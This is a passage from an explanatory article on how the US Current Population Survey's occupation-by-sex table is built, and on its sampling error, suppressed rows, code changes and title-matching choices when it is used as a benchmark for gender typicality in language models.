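# The US Current Population Survey's occupation-by-sex table as a benchmark for gender typicality in language models

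## What the Current Population Survey asks and how its occupation table is made

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly survey of US households that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that publishes the country's employment figures. The national unemployment rate comes from this survey, which grew out of a count of the unemployed that the Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era jobs agency, started in 1940. Each year the BLS also uses the survey to publish Table 11 of its annual averages, which lists the number of people employed in each occupation and the percentage of them who are women. The 2025 edition is in a BLS file named after its opening table, *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. The row "Registered nurses" lists 3,528, in thousands, and 87.3, which means that on average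 over the year about 3.5 million people in the US worked mainly as registered nurses and 87.3 percent of them were women.

Researchers use rows like these to study language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word. A model picks up the associations in that text, including which jobs go with "he" and which with "she". Suppose a model writes a hundred short stories about a nurse, and the nurse is a woman in 97 of them. To judge whether 97 is too many, a researcher needs a reference distribution, which is a set of shares to compare it with. If the researcher uses the table, the expected number is about 87, so the model overshoots by about ten. Repeating the exercise with carpenters, cashiers and a few hundred other occupations shows whether the model exaggerates in general. The table measures gender typicality in the workforce, meaning how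 strongly an occupation goes with women or with men among the people who do it. Typicality in text or in people's minds can be quite different, and researchers disagree about whether the workforce is the right standard. This section explains how the BLS arrives at a number like 87.3.

### The sample and its rotation

The survey uses a sample of addresses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey*, the Census Bureau divides the country into 1,983 areas, each a county or a few adjoining counties, and samples 863 of them. It always includes the most populous areas. It sorts the rest into groups within each state and draws one area from each group, with probability proportional to the area's population. It then draws addresses within the chosen areas from its master list of places where people live.

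Interviewers contact each sampled address in four consecutive months, then in another four after an eight-month break. One-eighth of the sample is new each month, three-quarters was also there the month before, and half was there a year earlier. The BLS values this overlap because it makes month-to-month change easier to measure. Users of the annual table tend to miss that the same household can supply up to four of the year's monthly answers, so a year of data contains far fewer different nurses, for example, than the total from adding the twelve monthly samples together.

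The Census Bureau also redraws the whole sample after each decennial census. It phased in the current sample, based on the 2020 census, between April 2025 and July 2026, so the 2025 table includes addresses from both the old and new samples. The BLS expected the change to have a negligible effect on published estimates.

Papers usually give the size of the survey as 60,000 households, which is roughly the number of occupied, eligible homes in a month's sample. Interviewers get answers from many fewer. The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, August 2025 Veterans Supplement* (2025) reports about 69,000 sampled addresses for that month, of which 59,500 were eligible and 41,500 completed interviews, a response rate of about 70 percent. In 2018 there were about 62,000 eligible homes and 54,000 interviews, or 87 percent, according to the *Current Population Survey* chapter of the Bureau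 of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods. In *CPS Response Rates*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics judges that the estimates have stayed reliable, but that a continued fall in response would gradually reduce the survey's ability to detect change, especially in estimates from small samples, which include most single rows of the occupation table.

### Who counts as employed, and in which job

Each month, interviewers ask about one week, generally the one that contains the 12th. The survey counts people as employed if, during that week, they did at least one hour of paid work, worked in their own business or on their own farm, or worked 15 hours or more without pay in a family member's business. It also counts people who had a job but were away from it for reasons such as illness, vacation, bad weather or a strike.

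Because one hour of work is enough to be counted, a student who works a single Saturday shift as a supermarket cashier adds as much to the row for cashiers as someone who works forty hours. The share of women in a row is therefore a share of people. Where women in an occupation work shorter hours than men, their share of the hours is smaller than the share in the table.

The table counts each employed person once. It lists someone with two jobs under the one where they worked the most hours that week or, if the hours were equal, the one they have held longest. For example, it counts a nurse who works 24 hours a week on a hospital ward and teaches 10 hours at a college among registered nurses, not postsecondary teachers.

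The interviewer records in words what kind of work the person does. Census Bureau staff later remove identifying details from the month's file, check the answers for consistency and assign each job a four-digit occupation code, which is used to place it in a row of the table. The codes derive from the Standard Occupational Classification, the federal government's common list of occupations. For example, carpenters have the Census code 6230, which corresponds to 47-2031 in the federal list. The code depends on the type of work, and the employer's line of business is classified separately by industry, so an accountant on a hospital's payroll counts as an accountant, not a health worker.

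Some codes are narrow, while others combine several occupations. Code 6220 covers brickmasons, blockmasons, stonemasons and the workers who place reinforcing iron, and code 9130 combines truck drivers with "driver/sales workers", who deliver goods and sell them on the route. People counted in the same row may have described their jobs in quite different words, and few will have used the row's official title. To compare a model's use of "teacher" or "doctor" with the table, a researcher has to decide which row or rows the word stands for, and that decision introduces errors of its own.

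### Who gives the answers

For a large part of the sample, someone else in the household reports the person's occupation, though papers that use the table often describe its figures as self-reported. Each month the interviewer tries to reach one person in the household, who answers the questions about work for every member aged 15 or over. A nurse's occupation may therefore be reported by her husband. NCES, the federal education statistics agency, also says in its description of the survey that an adult member of each household provides the information for all members. The Census Bureau's *OMB Information Collection Request Supporting Statement B* likewise counts one potential respondent per household, 133 million in all.

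How often a proxy answers is harder to establish, because neither agency appears to publish the proportion regularly. The public data files do include a code, described in IPUMS CPS's *LFPROXY*, for whether the labor force answers came from the person, a proxy or both. In Voxdash's *labor force information collected by self or proxy response*, a tally of the February 2023 records, 32.66 percent had the person's own answers, 31.35 percent had a proxy's, a trace had both, and almost 36 percent had no such code. Proxy answers therefore make up about 49 percent of the records that have a code. This is one month, counted by a private website, and it covers adults both in and out of work. About half seems a fair working figure, though the proportion among employed people could well be higher, since someone who is out at work is less likely to be the one who answers the survey.

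A relative who answers for a worker is less likely than the worker to know the exact job title or duties, and the BLS lists respondents' inability to give correct information among the errors unrelated to sample size. A vague answer will mostly put the worker in a neighboring row of the table, and the effect on the share of women depends on how much the two rows differ. If a son reports that his mother is "a nurse" when she is a nursing assistant, the error barely affects the shares, because women make up 87.3 percent of registered nurses and 86.9 percent of nursing assistants. Confusing a surgeon with another kind of physician matters more, because the shares are 25.9 and 41.7 percent. An outsider could also easily confuse paramedics (28.5 percent women) with emergency medical technicians (40.9 percent).

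### What the sex question records

Interviewers collect a household's demographic information in the first of eight interviews and check and update it in the other seven, according to the Census Bureau's *OMB Information Collection Request Supporting Statement A*. The Bureau submitted that document in 2025 to get the White House budget office's permission to keep asking these questions. Sex is one of the items, and it is recorded as either male or female. In the *Basic CPS Items Booklet*, which reproduces the questionnaire's items, the sex question carries the instruction "Ask only if necessary", so an interviewer who has just written down the names Maria and Tom can record their sex without asking. The "Women" column therefore covers people whom a household member, or sometimes the interviewer, identified as female.

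The basic interview has no question on gender identity, though the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics have looked into adding one. In a study by researchers at the two agencies, interviewers in four cities tested questions on sexual orientation and gender identity with 132 people. They mixed these with 46 questions from the existing survey, including some that people were known to find hard, to judge whether the new questions were harder or more sensitive than the old ones.

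Federal policy reversed in January 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which directs agencies to record sex only as male or female and to stop collecting information on gender identity. In *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026), the Williams Institute, a research center at the University of California, Los Angeles, counted 360 federal data collections that dropped at least one such measure within about a year. NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* (2025) reported that within weeks of the order, the Census Bureau had taken steps to remove gender identity questions from at least four of the surveys it conducts, including the National Crime Victimization Survey and the National Health Interview Survey.

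The order seems to have left the CPS unchanged because the basic interview had nothing for it to remove. Medina (2026), in *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau*, writes for an advocacy group that opposes the changes and would have reason to list every one. Her examples are the Household Pulse Survey, the Annual Business Survey and the halted research on the American Community Survey, but not the CPS. The Census Bureau's 2025 request also describes the basic interview as "relatively unchanged over the past 10 years". A researcher comparing the 2025 table with one from the late 2010s can treat the share of women as the same variable in both, at least as far as this question goes.

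The agencies plan to let households answer over the internet from 2027. With no interviewer, the form will presumably have to ask everyone their sex directly.

Because the survey records sex with only two values, the table counts a nonbinary worker as a man or a woman, depending on what the household reported. A language model may refer to a nurse as "they" throughout a story, and the table has no matching category for that output. Researchers have to drop such cases, split them between the two categories or report them separately, and their choice can affect the result.

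### From a month's answers to a year's percentage

The Census Bureau gives each person in the sample a weight for the number of people he or she represents. The base weight is the inverse of the person's chance of selection, so someone with a 1 in 3,000 chance starts with a weight of 3,000. The Bureau then raises the weights of interviewed households to make up for similar households in the same kind of area that gave no interview. A further correction, which involves race, accounts for the sample containing only some of the country's counties.

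The Bureau then adjusts the weights again so that the sample adds up to independent population estimates for each state, for combinations of age, sex and Hispanic origin, and for combinations of age, sex and race. These estimates start from the 2020 census and account for births, deaths and migration. If the month's interviews include too few young women, the young women in the sample get larger weights until the total is right. The BLS calculates its official figures with one more version of the weight, the composite weight. The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey Design and Methodology* (2019) is the agencies' full technical account of these procedures.

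None of the weighting steps uses occupation. The weights are adjusted to match population estimates of how many women aged 16 and over live in the United States, but they are not matched to any outside count of nurses or of male nurses. If male nurses were harder to reach than female nurses of the same age, race and state, the weights would not correct for this, and the table would overstate the share of nurses who are women.

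The BLS handbook gives the average weight as about 2,500, for a sample of 54,000 interviewed households. With 41,500 households and the same number of adults in each, it would be about 3,400. At that weight, the 3.5 million registered nurses in the 2025 table correspond to roughly a thousand nurses interviewed in a month. A row with 100,000 workers corresponds to about thirty interviewed workers, so small rows are much less exact.

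For each month, the sum of the weights of everyone whose main job falls in a row gives the number of people employed in it. The annual figure is the average of the monthly ones. The share of women follows from the two averages:

share of women = 100 × (average number of women in the row) ÷ (average number of all workers in the row)

The total line of the 2025 file can be used to check how the percentage of women is calculated. On average, 76.931 million women and 86.562 million men were employed, 163.493 million people in total. Dividing the number of women by the total gives the 47.1 percent in the table.

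The annual average normally covers twelve months, but the 2025 average covers eleven because nobody collected October's data during the federal government shutdown. The BLS warns that the 2025 annual estimates are "not strictly comparable" with those of other years. The missing month should make little difference for nurses, who work all year round, but it could matter somewhat more for seasonal work.

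Researchers can use the public records of individual answers to compute breakdowns that the BLS does not publish, such as the share of women among nurses under 30. Their results may not match the published table exactly, because the Census Bureau alters some details in the records to protect privacy. The Bureau cautions that estimates for small groups from these files will be close to the published ones but not identical.

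### The layout of the table

For each occupation, the table gives the total number employed, in thousands, and the percentages of that total who are women, White, Black or African American, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino. It has no column for men, but the survey has only two values for sex, so the share of men is the remainder, which is 12.7 percent for registered nurses.

The lines are nested. The whole workforce comes at the top, broad groups follow, narrower groups sit inside the broad ones, and the detailed occupations are at the bottom. The lines that lead down to the nurses in the 2025 table are these:

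| Line in the table | Total employed (thousands) | Women (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 16 years and over | 163,493 | 47.1 |
| Management, professional, and related occupations | 71,338 | 52.2 |
| Professional and related occupations | 40,289 | 57.3 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical occupations | 10,364 | 75.3 |
| Registered nurses | 3,528 | 87.3 |
| Nurse anesthetists | 25 | – |
| Nurse midwives | 11 | – |
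| Nurse practitioners | 325 | 90.5 |

A program that reads the file has to distinguish occupation groups from individual occupations, because their printed lines look much alike. Otherwise it will treat "Professional and related occupations" as a job and count its 40 million workers a second time.

The dashes beside nurse anesthetists and nurse midwives mark suppressed rows. For these occupations, the BLS prints the total but withholds all the percentages because they would be based on too few workers. In the 2025 table, this happens to occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers. The table gives a share of women for statisticians (32.8 percent), who are listed at 50,000, but not for environmental engineers, who are listed at 49,000. The suppressed rows include many jobs that people writing test sentences for a model might think of at once, such as actors, economists, mathematicians, optometrists,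 athletes and fashion designers. The row for survey researchers shows a total of 0, which means an estimate of fewer than 500 people because the table counts in thousands.

The detailed rows also vary widely in size and in how similar the jobs within them are. "Managers, all other" has 5.471 million workers, more than the row for registered nurses, and consists of managers who fit none of the named kinds. Its share of women, 37.7 percent, is an average over jobs that may have little in common. "Other physicians" similarly covers every doctor who is not a surgeon, radiologist or emergency physician.

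### People and jobs that the table leaves out

The table counts each worker only in their main job, so it leaves out second jobs. This probably matters most for work that people do on the side. Someone who works in an office by day and teaches piano two evenings a week is counted only under the office occupation.

The table also leaves out the unemployed, who averaged 7.3 million in 2025. The survey records their last job, but the table covers only people in work. It therefore also omits the 102.8 million people aged 16 and over who were neither working nor looking for work. Housework in one's own home and volunteering do not count as employment, so the table has no row for homemakers, although the word "homemaker" is common in text and appears in lists of supposedly female occupations.

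The survey covers only civilians living outside institutions. The table excludes people on active duty in the armed forces, so it has no row for "soldier", although the Census classification includes a code for military occupations. The survey also excludes people in prisons and nursing homes, who made up nearly all of the 3.8 million residents of institutions in the 2020 census. The table therefore omits the work that some prisoners do, for instance in kitchens and laundries. Since 2017 the Census Bureau has also kept college dormitories out of the sample, reasoning that most of the students in them have a usual home elsewhere.

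The survey's sample covers only the 50 states and the District of Columbia. It includes foreign citizens who live there, except those who live on embassy premises, and excludes workers in Puerto Rico and in foreign countries. The 2025 table therefore gives the share of women among nurses and teachers who worked in the United States in that year, whereas a language model's training text comes from many countries and decades and may describe nurses in Manila or teachers in a novel from 1950.

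## How exact the percentages are and how they change from year to year

The BLS prints every share of women to one decimal place, whether the occupation has three million workers or fifty thousand. For registered nurses, the true share in 2025 was probably within about 1.3 points of the printed 87.3%. For statisticians, an occupation barely large enough to be published, the printed 32.8% could easily be off by 15 points. If a researcher treats both figures as exact, errors in the survey will be counted as errors by the model.

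### What the suppression rule guarantees

Table 11 gives percentages only for occupations with at least 50,000 workers. This is stricter than the general minimum of 35,000 people for yearly averages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018). The 2019 table appears to have the same cutoff as the 2025 one, since it gives a percentage for budget analysts (51,000 workers) but a dash for archivists and curators (48,000).

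An occupation with 50,000 workers is represented by roughly 15 people interviewed in a month, because each person in the sample currently stands for about 3,400 people on average. For statisticians, about five of the 15 would be women. Most of the same people are interviewed again the next month, so the whole year's figure comes from something like 50 different statisticians.

Occupations near the minimum size for a published percentage can also gain or lose one from year to year. Materials engineers had no published percentage in 2019, when estimated employment was 44,000, but had one in 2025 (19.8 percent), when it was 56,000. A study that repeats an older comparison with a newer table will therefore have a slightly different list of occupations.

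### The standard error of a share

The usual measure of this kind of imprecision is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate from a sample typically falls from the figure that a full count would give. The BLS formula for a percentage in an annual average is:

standard error = f × √[ (α + βy) ÷ y × p × (100 − p) ]

Here p is the percentage, y is the number of people it is a percentage of, and f converts a one-month error into an error for the yearly average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) fits the constants α and β to groups of similar estimates and publishes them, along with f, in a spreadsheet. It last updated the spreadsheet in October 2023, according to its *Reliability of Current Population Survey estimates*. The 2018 guide gives an example for a single month in which 17.3 percent of 156 million employed people worked part-time. With α = −1,636.59 and β = 0.00002042,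 the standard error is 0.12 percentage points.

Those constants work for national totals but not for a single occupation. With a base of 50,000 people, α + βy comes to about −1,636, which has no real square root. The term can instead be approximated from the average weight, which it would equal in a simple random sample. The survey is a little less precise than a simple random sample, partly because its addresses are concentrated in certain counties. In the guide's example for unemployed men, the matching term is about 3,260, or 1.3 times the average weight at the time, about 2,500. Applying the same ratio to today's average weight of 3,400 gives about 4,400.

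That leaves f. Households stay in the sample for several months, and a person's sex and occupation seldom change in that time, so twelve monthly samples hold about as much information as three independent ones. Working through the rotation pattern month by month gives an f of about 0.56. The same reasoning gives 0.88 for a quarterly average, close to the 0.86 in one of the guide's own examples. The two rows then work out as follows:

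- Registered nurses: 0.56 × √(4,400 ÷ 3,528,000 × 87.3 × 12.7) = 0.66 points
- Statisticians: 0.56 × √(4,400 ÷ 50,000 × 32.8 × 67.2) = 7.8 points

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. It runs from 86.0 to 88.6 percent for nurses and from about 18 to 48 percent for statisticians. The BLS usually uses the 90 percent level, or 1.645 standard errors, which narrows the margins to 1.1 points for nurses and 13 for statisticians. These figures are rough, so a study whose conclusion depends on a difference of a point or two should take its constants from the BLS spreadsheet.

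The formula fails at the extremes. In 2025 the table lists skincare specialists as 100.0 percent women, which makes p × (100 − p) zero and so implies no error. The row has 113,000 workers, or about 33 interviews a month. One man interviewed in one month would have lowered the share to about 99.7 percent, so the year's interviews almost certainly included no male skincare specialist. Some surely exist in the country, and with roughly 110 different women and no men in the sample, the true share of men could be as high as about 3 percent. The same caution applies to brickmasons, blockmasons and stonemasons, at 0.0 percent women. With such rows, a ratio of women to men can require dividing by zero, and a log ratio can require the logarithm of zero.

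### Noise and real change from 2019 to 2025

Comparing the 2025 table with the 2019 one, which the BLS published under the title *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, gives a rough idea of how much the shares change. The last column below shows how large a change sampling error alone could plausibly produce at the 95 percent level, using the approximation above and the lower average weight for 2019.

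| Row | Women 2019 (percent) | Women 2025 (percent) | Change | Margin for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 27.6 | 33.0 | +5.4 | ±3.4 |
| Lawyers | 36.4 | 42.9 | +6.5 | ±4.3 |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 80.5 | 79.2 | −1.3 | ±2.0 |
| Budget analysts | 60.4 | 60.3 | −0.1 | ±19 |
| Tax examiners, collectors and revenue agents | 69.2 | 55.3 | −13.9 | ±20 |
| Statisticians | 52.4 | 32.8 | −19.6 | ±18 |

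The increases in women's share of chief executives and lawyers are probably real. Each occupation has more than a million workers in both years, and each change is about three times its standard error. Women's share of all management occupations, a group of about 20 million workers that includes chief executives, also rose, from 40.0 to 41.8 percent. If a 2026 model writes 43 percent of its lawyers as women, comparing it with the 2019 table would overstate how far it departs from the current workforce.

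Women's share of tax examiners changed more than twice as much as their share of lawyers, but the change is well within what chance could produce, so it is not good evidence that women left the occupation. The share for budget analysts hardly changed, but this is mostly luck, since its margin of error is just as wide.

The 19.6-point fall in the women's share of statisticians is harder to interpret. It is slightly larger than the margin of error, which would normally be evidence of a real change. But a few hundred occupations have a published share in both years, and about one in twenty would exceed the margin by chance alone, so singling out the most dramatic change proves little. The number of statisticians also halved, from 101,000 to 50,000, while the neighboring row for other mathematical occupations grew from 22,000 to 486,000. New occupation codes probably moved people, especially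 data scientists, into that row. Some of the fall would then come from counting a different set of people.

A researcher who needs the percentage for a small occupation can average several years. This reduces sampling error, but by less than it would if each year's sample were independent, because half of each month's addresses were also in the sample a year earlier.

### Breaks caused by new occupation codes

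The survey switched to new occupation codes in January 2020, so the 2019 table is the last to use the old ones. Many occupations kept their names, but the new codes split others into separate rows, which can change a researcher's results even when nobody has changed jobs.

"Counselors" was one row in 2019, with 927,000 workers, 75.7 percent of them women. The 2025 table splits it into six rows: substance abuse counselors, educational and career counselors, marriage and family therapists, mental health counselors, rehabilitation counselors and all other counselors. The BLS gives no percentages for two of them because they are too small. The other four range from 72.6 to 79.8 percent women, and together they are 75.8 percent women, almost the same as in 2019.

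Changes in a row can be misleading when an occupation is split into two. The web developer row fell from 193,000 workers in 2019 to 66,000, and its share of women fell from 41.4 to 36.8 percent. Over the same period, a new row appeared for web and digital interface designers, with 69,000 workers, 57.0 percent of them women. The two rows combined are 47.1 percent women, which suggests a small rise since 2019 rather than a decline, though the rise is within the margin of error.

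Splits can also reveal differences that the older table averaged away. In 2019, marketing and sales managers shared a row that was 48.5 percent women. The 2025 table separates them, at 59.4 percent for marketing managers and 33.2 percent for sales managers. A model that makes most of its sales managers men would seem strongly stereotyped compared with the 2019 figure, but roughly right compared with the 2025 figure. Other splits lose information. Psychologists were 79.7 percent women in 2019, but the rows for clinical and school psychologists are now too small to publish, which leaves only "Other psychologists", at 71.3 percent.

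One way to compare occupations across years is to use codes that someone has already made consistent over time. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a US research group, did this for a brief that follows occupations over fifty years. It used occupation codes that IPUMS, a project that prepares census and survey records for researchers, has matched to the 2010 categories. The brief covers only workers aged 25 to 54 and uses the survey's annual supplement, so its shares will not match those in Table 11.

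### October 2025, population estimates and response rates

The 2025 averages lack October because the federal government shut down on October 1 and reopened only in mid-November, long after the week that the October interviews would have covered. This reduces precision less than one might expect, because every household due for an October interview was also due for one in September or November, so the year's sample contains nearly as many different people as it otherwise would. The gap could still distort the annual figure for a seasonal job, but even if the share of women in an occupation were five points higher in October than in the rest of the year, leaving the month out would lower the annual figure by only about 0.4 points.

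New population estimates also cause breaks in the series. The BLS introduces them each January and does not normally revise earlier years to match. It puts the civilian population aged 16 and over at 268.6 million in 2024 and 273.7 million in 2025. That rise of 5.1 million followed one of 1.6 million the year before, and revised estimates are likely to account for much of the difference. Comparing the number of nurses in 2024 and 2025 would therefore be risky. Comparing the share of women is much safer, because the estimates rose by almost the same proportion for men (1.9 percent) and women (1.8 percent). The February issue of the BLS's monthly jobs report, *Employment Situation* (2026), includes two tables on the latest adjustments.

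The percentages in the next annual table may still change somewhat. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*, the number of employed men fell by 1.3 million between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while employed women increased by 0.6 million. Women's share of all workers rose from 46.8 to 47.4 percent over that year, whereas it had changed by only 0.1 percentage points between the annual averages for 2019 and 2025.

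The fall in response has had a more lasting effect on precision. The planned sample has not shrunk much, and in July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still put it at about 60,000 households a month. But completed interviews have fallen from 54,000 a month in 2018 to 41,500, which by itself makes every standard error about 14 percent larger.

Lower response also raises the risk of bias, which the standard error does not cover. Suppose 86.0 percent of nurses are women, and male nurses are 10 percent less likely to take part than other men of the same age and race. Since the weights ignore occupation, the table would show 87.2 percent. This 1.2-point error is about as large as the sampling margin for nurses, and a bigger sample would not remove it. Nobody knows whether male nurses are less likely to respond, so the example shows only how large such an error could be.

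### A larger survey with similar figures

The Census Bureau also publishes a comparable table, *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026), from a much larger household survey, the American Community Survey. That survey goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year, roughly fifteen times as many as the CPS reaches, not counting repeat interviews. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so margins of error for national shares should be about a quarter as wide. For an occupation the size of statisticians, that would mean about ±4 points instead of ±15.

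The American Community Survey also publishes a margin of error with each count, so users don't have to do the calculation above. The margins are still wide for small populations. One 2024 table for such a population lists 1,643 registered nurses, plus or minus 624, and 497 other nurses, plus or minus 582. Estimates of the share of women in an occupation in one state or city will have the same problem as the small rows of the CPS.

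The American Community Survey table gives counts by sex instead of percentages, and its categories are broader, with all physicians and surgeons grouped together, for example, and all therapists. The survey's public records list finer occupations but take more work to use. Unlike the CPS, the survey collects one set of answers from each sampled address, mostly through a form that a household member fills in, and it includes people in dormitories and institutions. Small differences between the two sources are therefore to be expected even where both samples are large. The American Community Survey is the better reference for a study that depends on small occupations because its sample is larger, but the CPS table is precise enough for a study of a few dozen common jobs.

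### How large a gap has to be

Sampling error in the table affects summary scores as well as single rows. Even a model that reproduced the true workforce perfectly would differ from the table by an average of about half a point for rows the size of registered nurses and about six points for rows the size of statisticians. A study that takes an equally weighted average of the absolute gaps over all occupations will therefore report some error for any model. Some rows are also at 0 or 100 percent partly by chance, and an accurate model will look too moderate on them. Weighting rows by their number of workers, or dropping the small ones, reduces both effects.

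The table below shows roughly how far a model's share for a single occupation must be from the CPS share for sampling error in the CPS to be an implausible explanation. It uses the 95 percent level and treats the model's share as exact.

| Workers in the row | Share of women near 50 percent | Share near 10 or 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 16 points | 10 points |
| 100,000 | 12 points | 7 points |
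| 250,000 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 1 million | 4 points | 2 points |
| 3.5 million | 2 points | 1 point |

The model's share also has a margin of error, because it comes from a limited number of outputs. For the model that made the nurse a woman in 97 of 100 stories, the margin is about 3.3 points, and the table's margin is 1.3 points. The combined margin, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 3.6 points. The gap between the model's share and the table's is 9.7 points, which is larger than that margin, so the model writes a larger share of female nurses than the workforce has.

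If the same model made the statistician a woman in 50 of 100 stories, the gap would be larger, at 17.2 points, but the combined margin would be about 18, so the researcher could not say that the model differs from the workforce. Asking for ten thousand stories would reduce the combined margin only to about 15 points, because the table's own margin of ±15 would remain.

For the largest rows, sampling error matters less than other errors, such as uneven response and relatives misreporting a job. Even for a large row such as nurses, a gap of less than about three points is too small to interpret. For a row of 100,000 workers with a fairly even mix of men and women, the gap should be at least 12 points to be interpretable.

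## Matching everyday job titles to rows of the table

The 2025 table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has no row called "Cleaners", "Teachers" or "Doctors", so a researcher who asks a model for stories about a cleaner, a teacher or a doctor has to choose the row or rows that match each word. This step, called title matching, can matter far more than sampling error. For example, "cleaner" could reasonably mean janitors and building cleaners, who are 36.2 percent women, or maids and housekeeping cleaners, who are 86.4 percent women. The two figures are 50 points apart, while each has a sampling margin of about 2 points.

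Researchers deal with this in five ways:

- They take the nearest row. "Carpenter" becomes "Carpenters" and "nurse" becomes "Registered nurses". This works when one row holds nearly everyone the word describes.
- They merge several rows and weight each by the number of people employed in it.
- They use a broad group, one of the table's own subtotal lines, such as "Education, training, and library occupations". These lines usually include some jobs that the word does not describe.
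- They use a stand-in, meaning a row for a similar job, when the table has no row for the word itself.
- They drop the word. "Soldier" and "homemaker" have no row at all, and "actor" has a suppressed one.

Dropping a job title that has no clear row avoids a bad match, but it also changes the mix of jobs on the list. Titles with an obvious row are often trades or licensed professions with few women or few men, such as electricians (3.5 percent women) and dental hygienists (95.0 percent). Vaguer titles, which spread over many rows, can be more evenly split between women and men. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) puts managers at 40.5 percent women, analysts at 44.9 percent and designers at 56.4 percent. Dropping such titles leaves more of the list at the extremes, which tends to raise the correlation between a model's shares and the table's even though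 the model is the same.

### Merging rows

If row 1 has n₁ workers and a share of women s₁, row 2 has n₂ and s₂, and so on, the merged share is:

merged share = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

For "cleaner", that is (2,341 × 36.2 + 1,392 × 86.4) ÷ (2,341 + 1,392), or 54.9 percent. Other choices give quite different answers:

| Match for "cleaner" | Workers (thousands) | Women (percent) |
|---|---|---|
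| Janitors and building cleaners | 2,341 | 36.2 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 1,392 | 86.4 |
| Both rows, weighted | 3,733 | 54.9 |
| Both rows, unweighted | 3,733 | 61.3 |
| Both rows and cleaners of vehicles and equipment, weighted | 4,129 | 51.6 |
| Broad group: building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 5,708 | 41.3 |

If a model makes the cleaner a woman in 60 of 100 stories, its share of women is 24 points too high compared with the janitors' row and 26 points too low compared with the housekeepers' row. It is about right compared with the merged share, since 100 stories give a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Some tests only label each occupation female or male, depending on which side of 50 percent its share of women falls. In those tests, the choice of match determines the label. Matching "cleaner" to the broad group makes it a male job because that group includes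 1.1 million landscaping workers, of whom 7.9 percent are women.

The unweighted average counts every row equally, so 1.4 million housekeepers count as much as 2.3 million janitors. It differs from the weighted average when larger rows have systematically higher or lower shares than smaller ones. Women are 25.9 percent of surgeons and 41.7 percent of "Other physicians", for an unweighted average of 33.8 percent. The weighted average is 40.5 percent, because there are 929,000 other physicians and only 73,000 surgeons.

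An unweighted average also depends on how finely the classification divides a job. If the next edition split janitors into two rows, each with the same share of women as the current row, the unweighted figure for "cleaner" would drop from 61.3 to 52.9 percent with no change in the workforce, while the weighted figure would stay the same.

Weighting by employment has its own assumption, which is that people use the word equally often for every worker in the merged rows. In general, the right reference for a word is:

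share for the word = (proportion of its uses that refer to row 1) × s₁ + (proportion that refer to row 2) × s₂ + …

Janitors are 63 percent of the workers in the two cleaning rows. But American writers may well call someone who cleans hotel rooms a housekeeper or a maid, and use "cleaner" more for people who clean offices. If more than about 73 percent of the people called cleaners were janitors, the reference share of women would fall below 50 percent and the label would change. A researcher can check this by counting how many cleaners in a sample of the model's own stories work in offices and how many work in hotels or private homes.

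"Teacher" is a case where the merged share is fairly safe:

| Match for "teacher" | Workers (thousands) | Women (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 644 | 97.1 |
| Special education teachers | 349 | 84.7 |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 3,511 | 79.2 |
| Secondary school teachers | 790 | 56.5 |
| Postsecondary teachers | 1,058 | 52.3 |
| All rows above except postsecondary, weighted | 5,294 | 78.4 |
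| All five rows, weighted | 6,352 | 74.0 |
| Broad group: education, training, and library | 9,452 | 74.4 |

The single rows are as much as 45 points apart, but the merged figures, the broad group and the unweighted average of the five rows (74.0 percent) all lie between 74 and 78.4 percent women. A single row makes sense only if the prompt or the story gives the setting, such as a kindergarten or a university. The broad group is close to the merged figure partly by luck, because about a fifth of its workers are teaching assistants, librarians and others who are not teachers, and their share of women is similar.

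### Bounds for suppressed rows

The table has four rows for physicians but suppresses the share of women in two of them, emergency medicine physicians (25,000 workers) and radiologists (19,000). A researcher therefore cannot calculate an exact merged share for "doctor", but can use the row totals to work out the lowest and highest possible values.

The two published rows contain about 406,000 women, and all four rows together have 1,046,000 workers. Women's share of the merged group would be 38.8 percent (406 ÷ 1,046) if every emergency physician and radiologist were a man, and 43.0 percent (450 ÷ 1,046) if they were all women. The gap between these bounds always equals the suppressed rows' share of the merged workers, here 44 ÷ 1,046, or 4.2 percent.

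These limits are wider than they need to be, since neither specialty is likely to be all men or all women. If both shares are between 20 and 50 percent, the merged share is between 39.7 and 40.9 percent. Leaving out the suppressed rows gives 40.5 percent, which is within that range. The sampling margin for a group of about a million workers is around 4 points, so the missing rows add little uncertainty to "doctor".

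For "psychologist", the table gives the share of women only in the row "Other psychologists" (152,000 workers, 71.3 percent women). The clinical and school rows have 65,000 workers between them and no published share, so the share for all psychologists could be anywhere from 49.9 to 79.9 percent. The published 71.3 percent is a reasonable guess for the whole group, but using it assumes that clinical and school psychologists, who are almost a third of the total, have the same share of women.

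Researchers sometimes try to recover a suppressed share by subtracting the published rows from the broad group, but this rarely helps. The group that contains physicians has 13 suppressed rows, so subtraction could give only their combined share. Even where only one row is suppressed, subtraction would give the same estimate that the BLS chose to withhold.

### The matches that researchers chose

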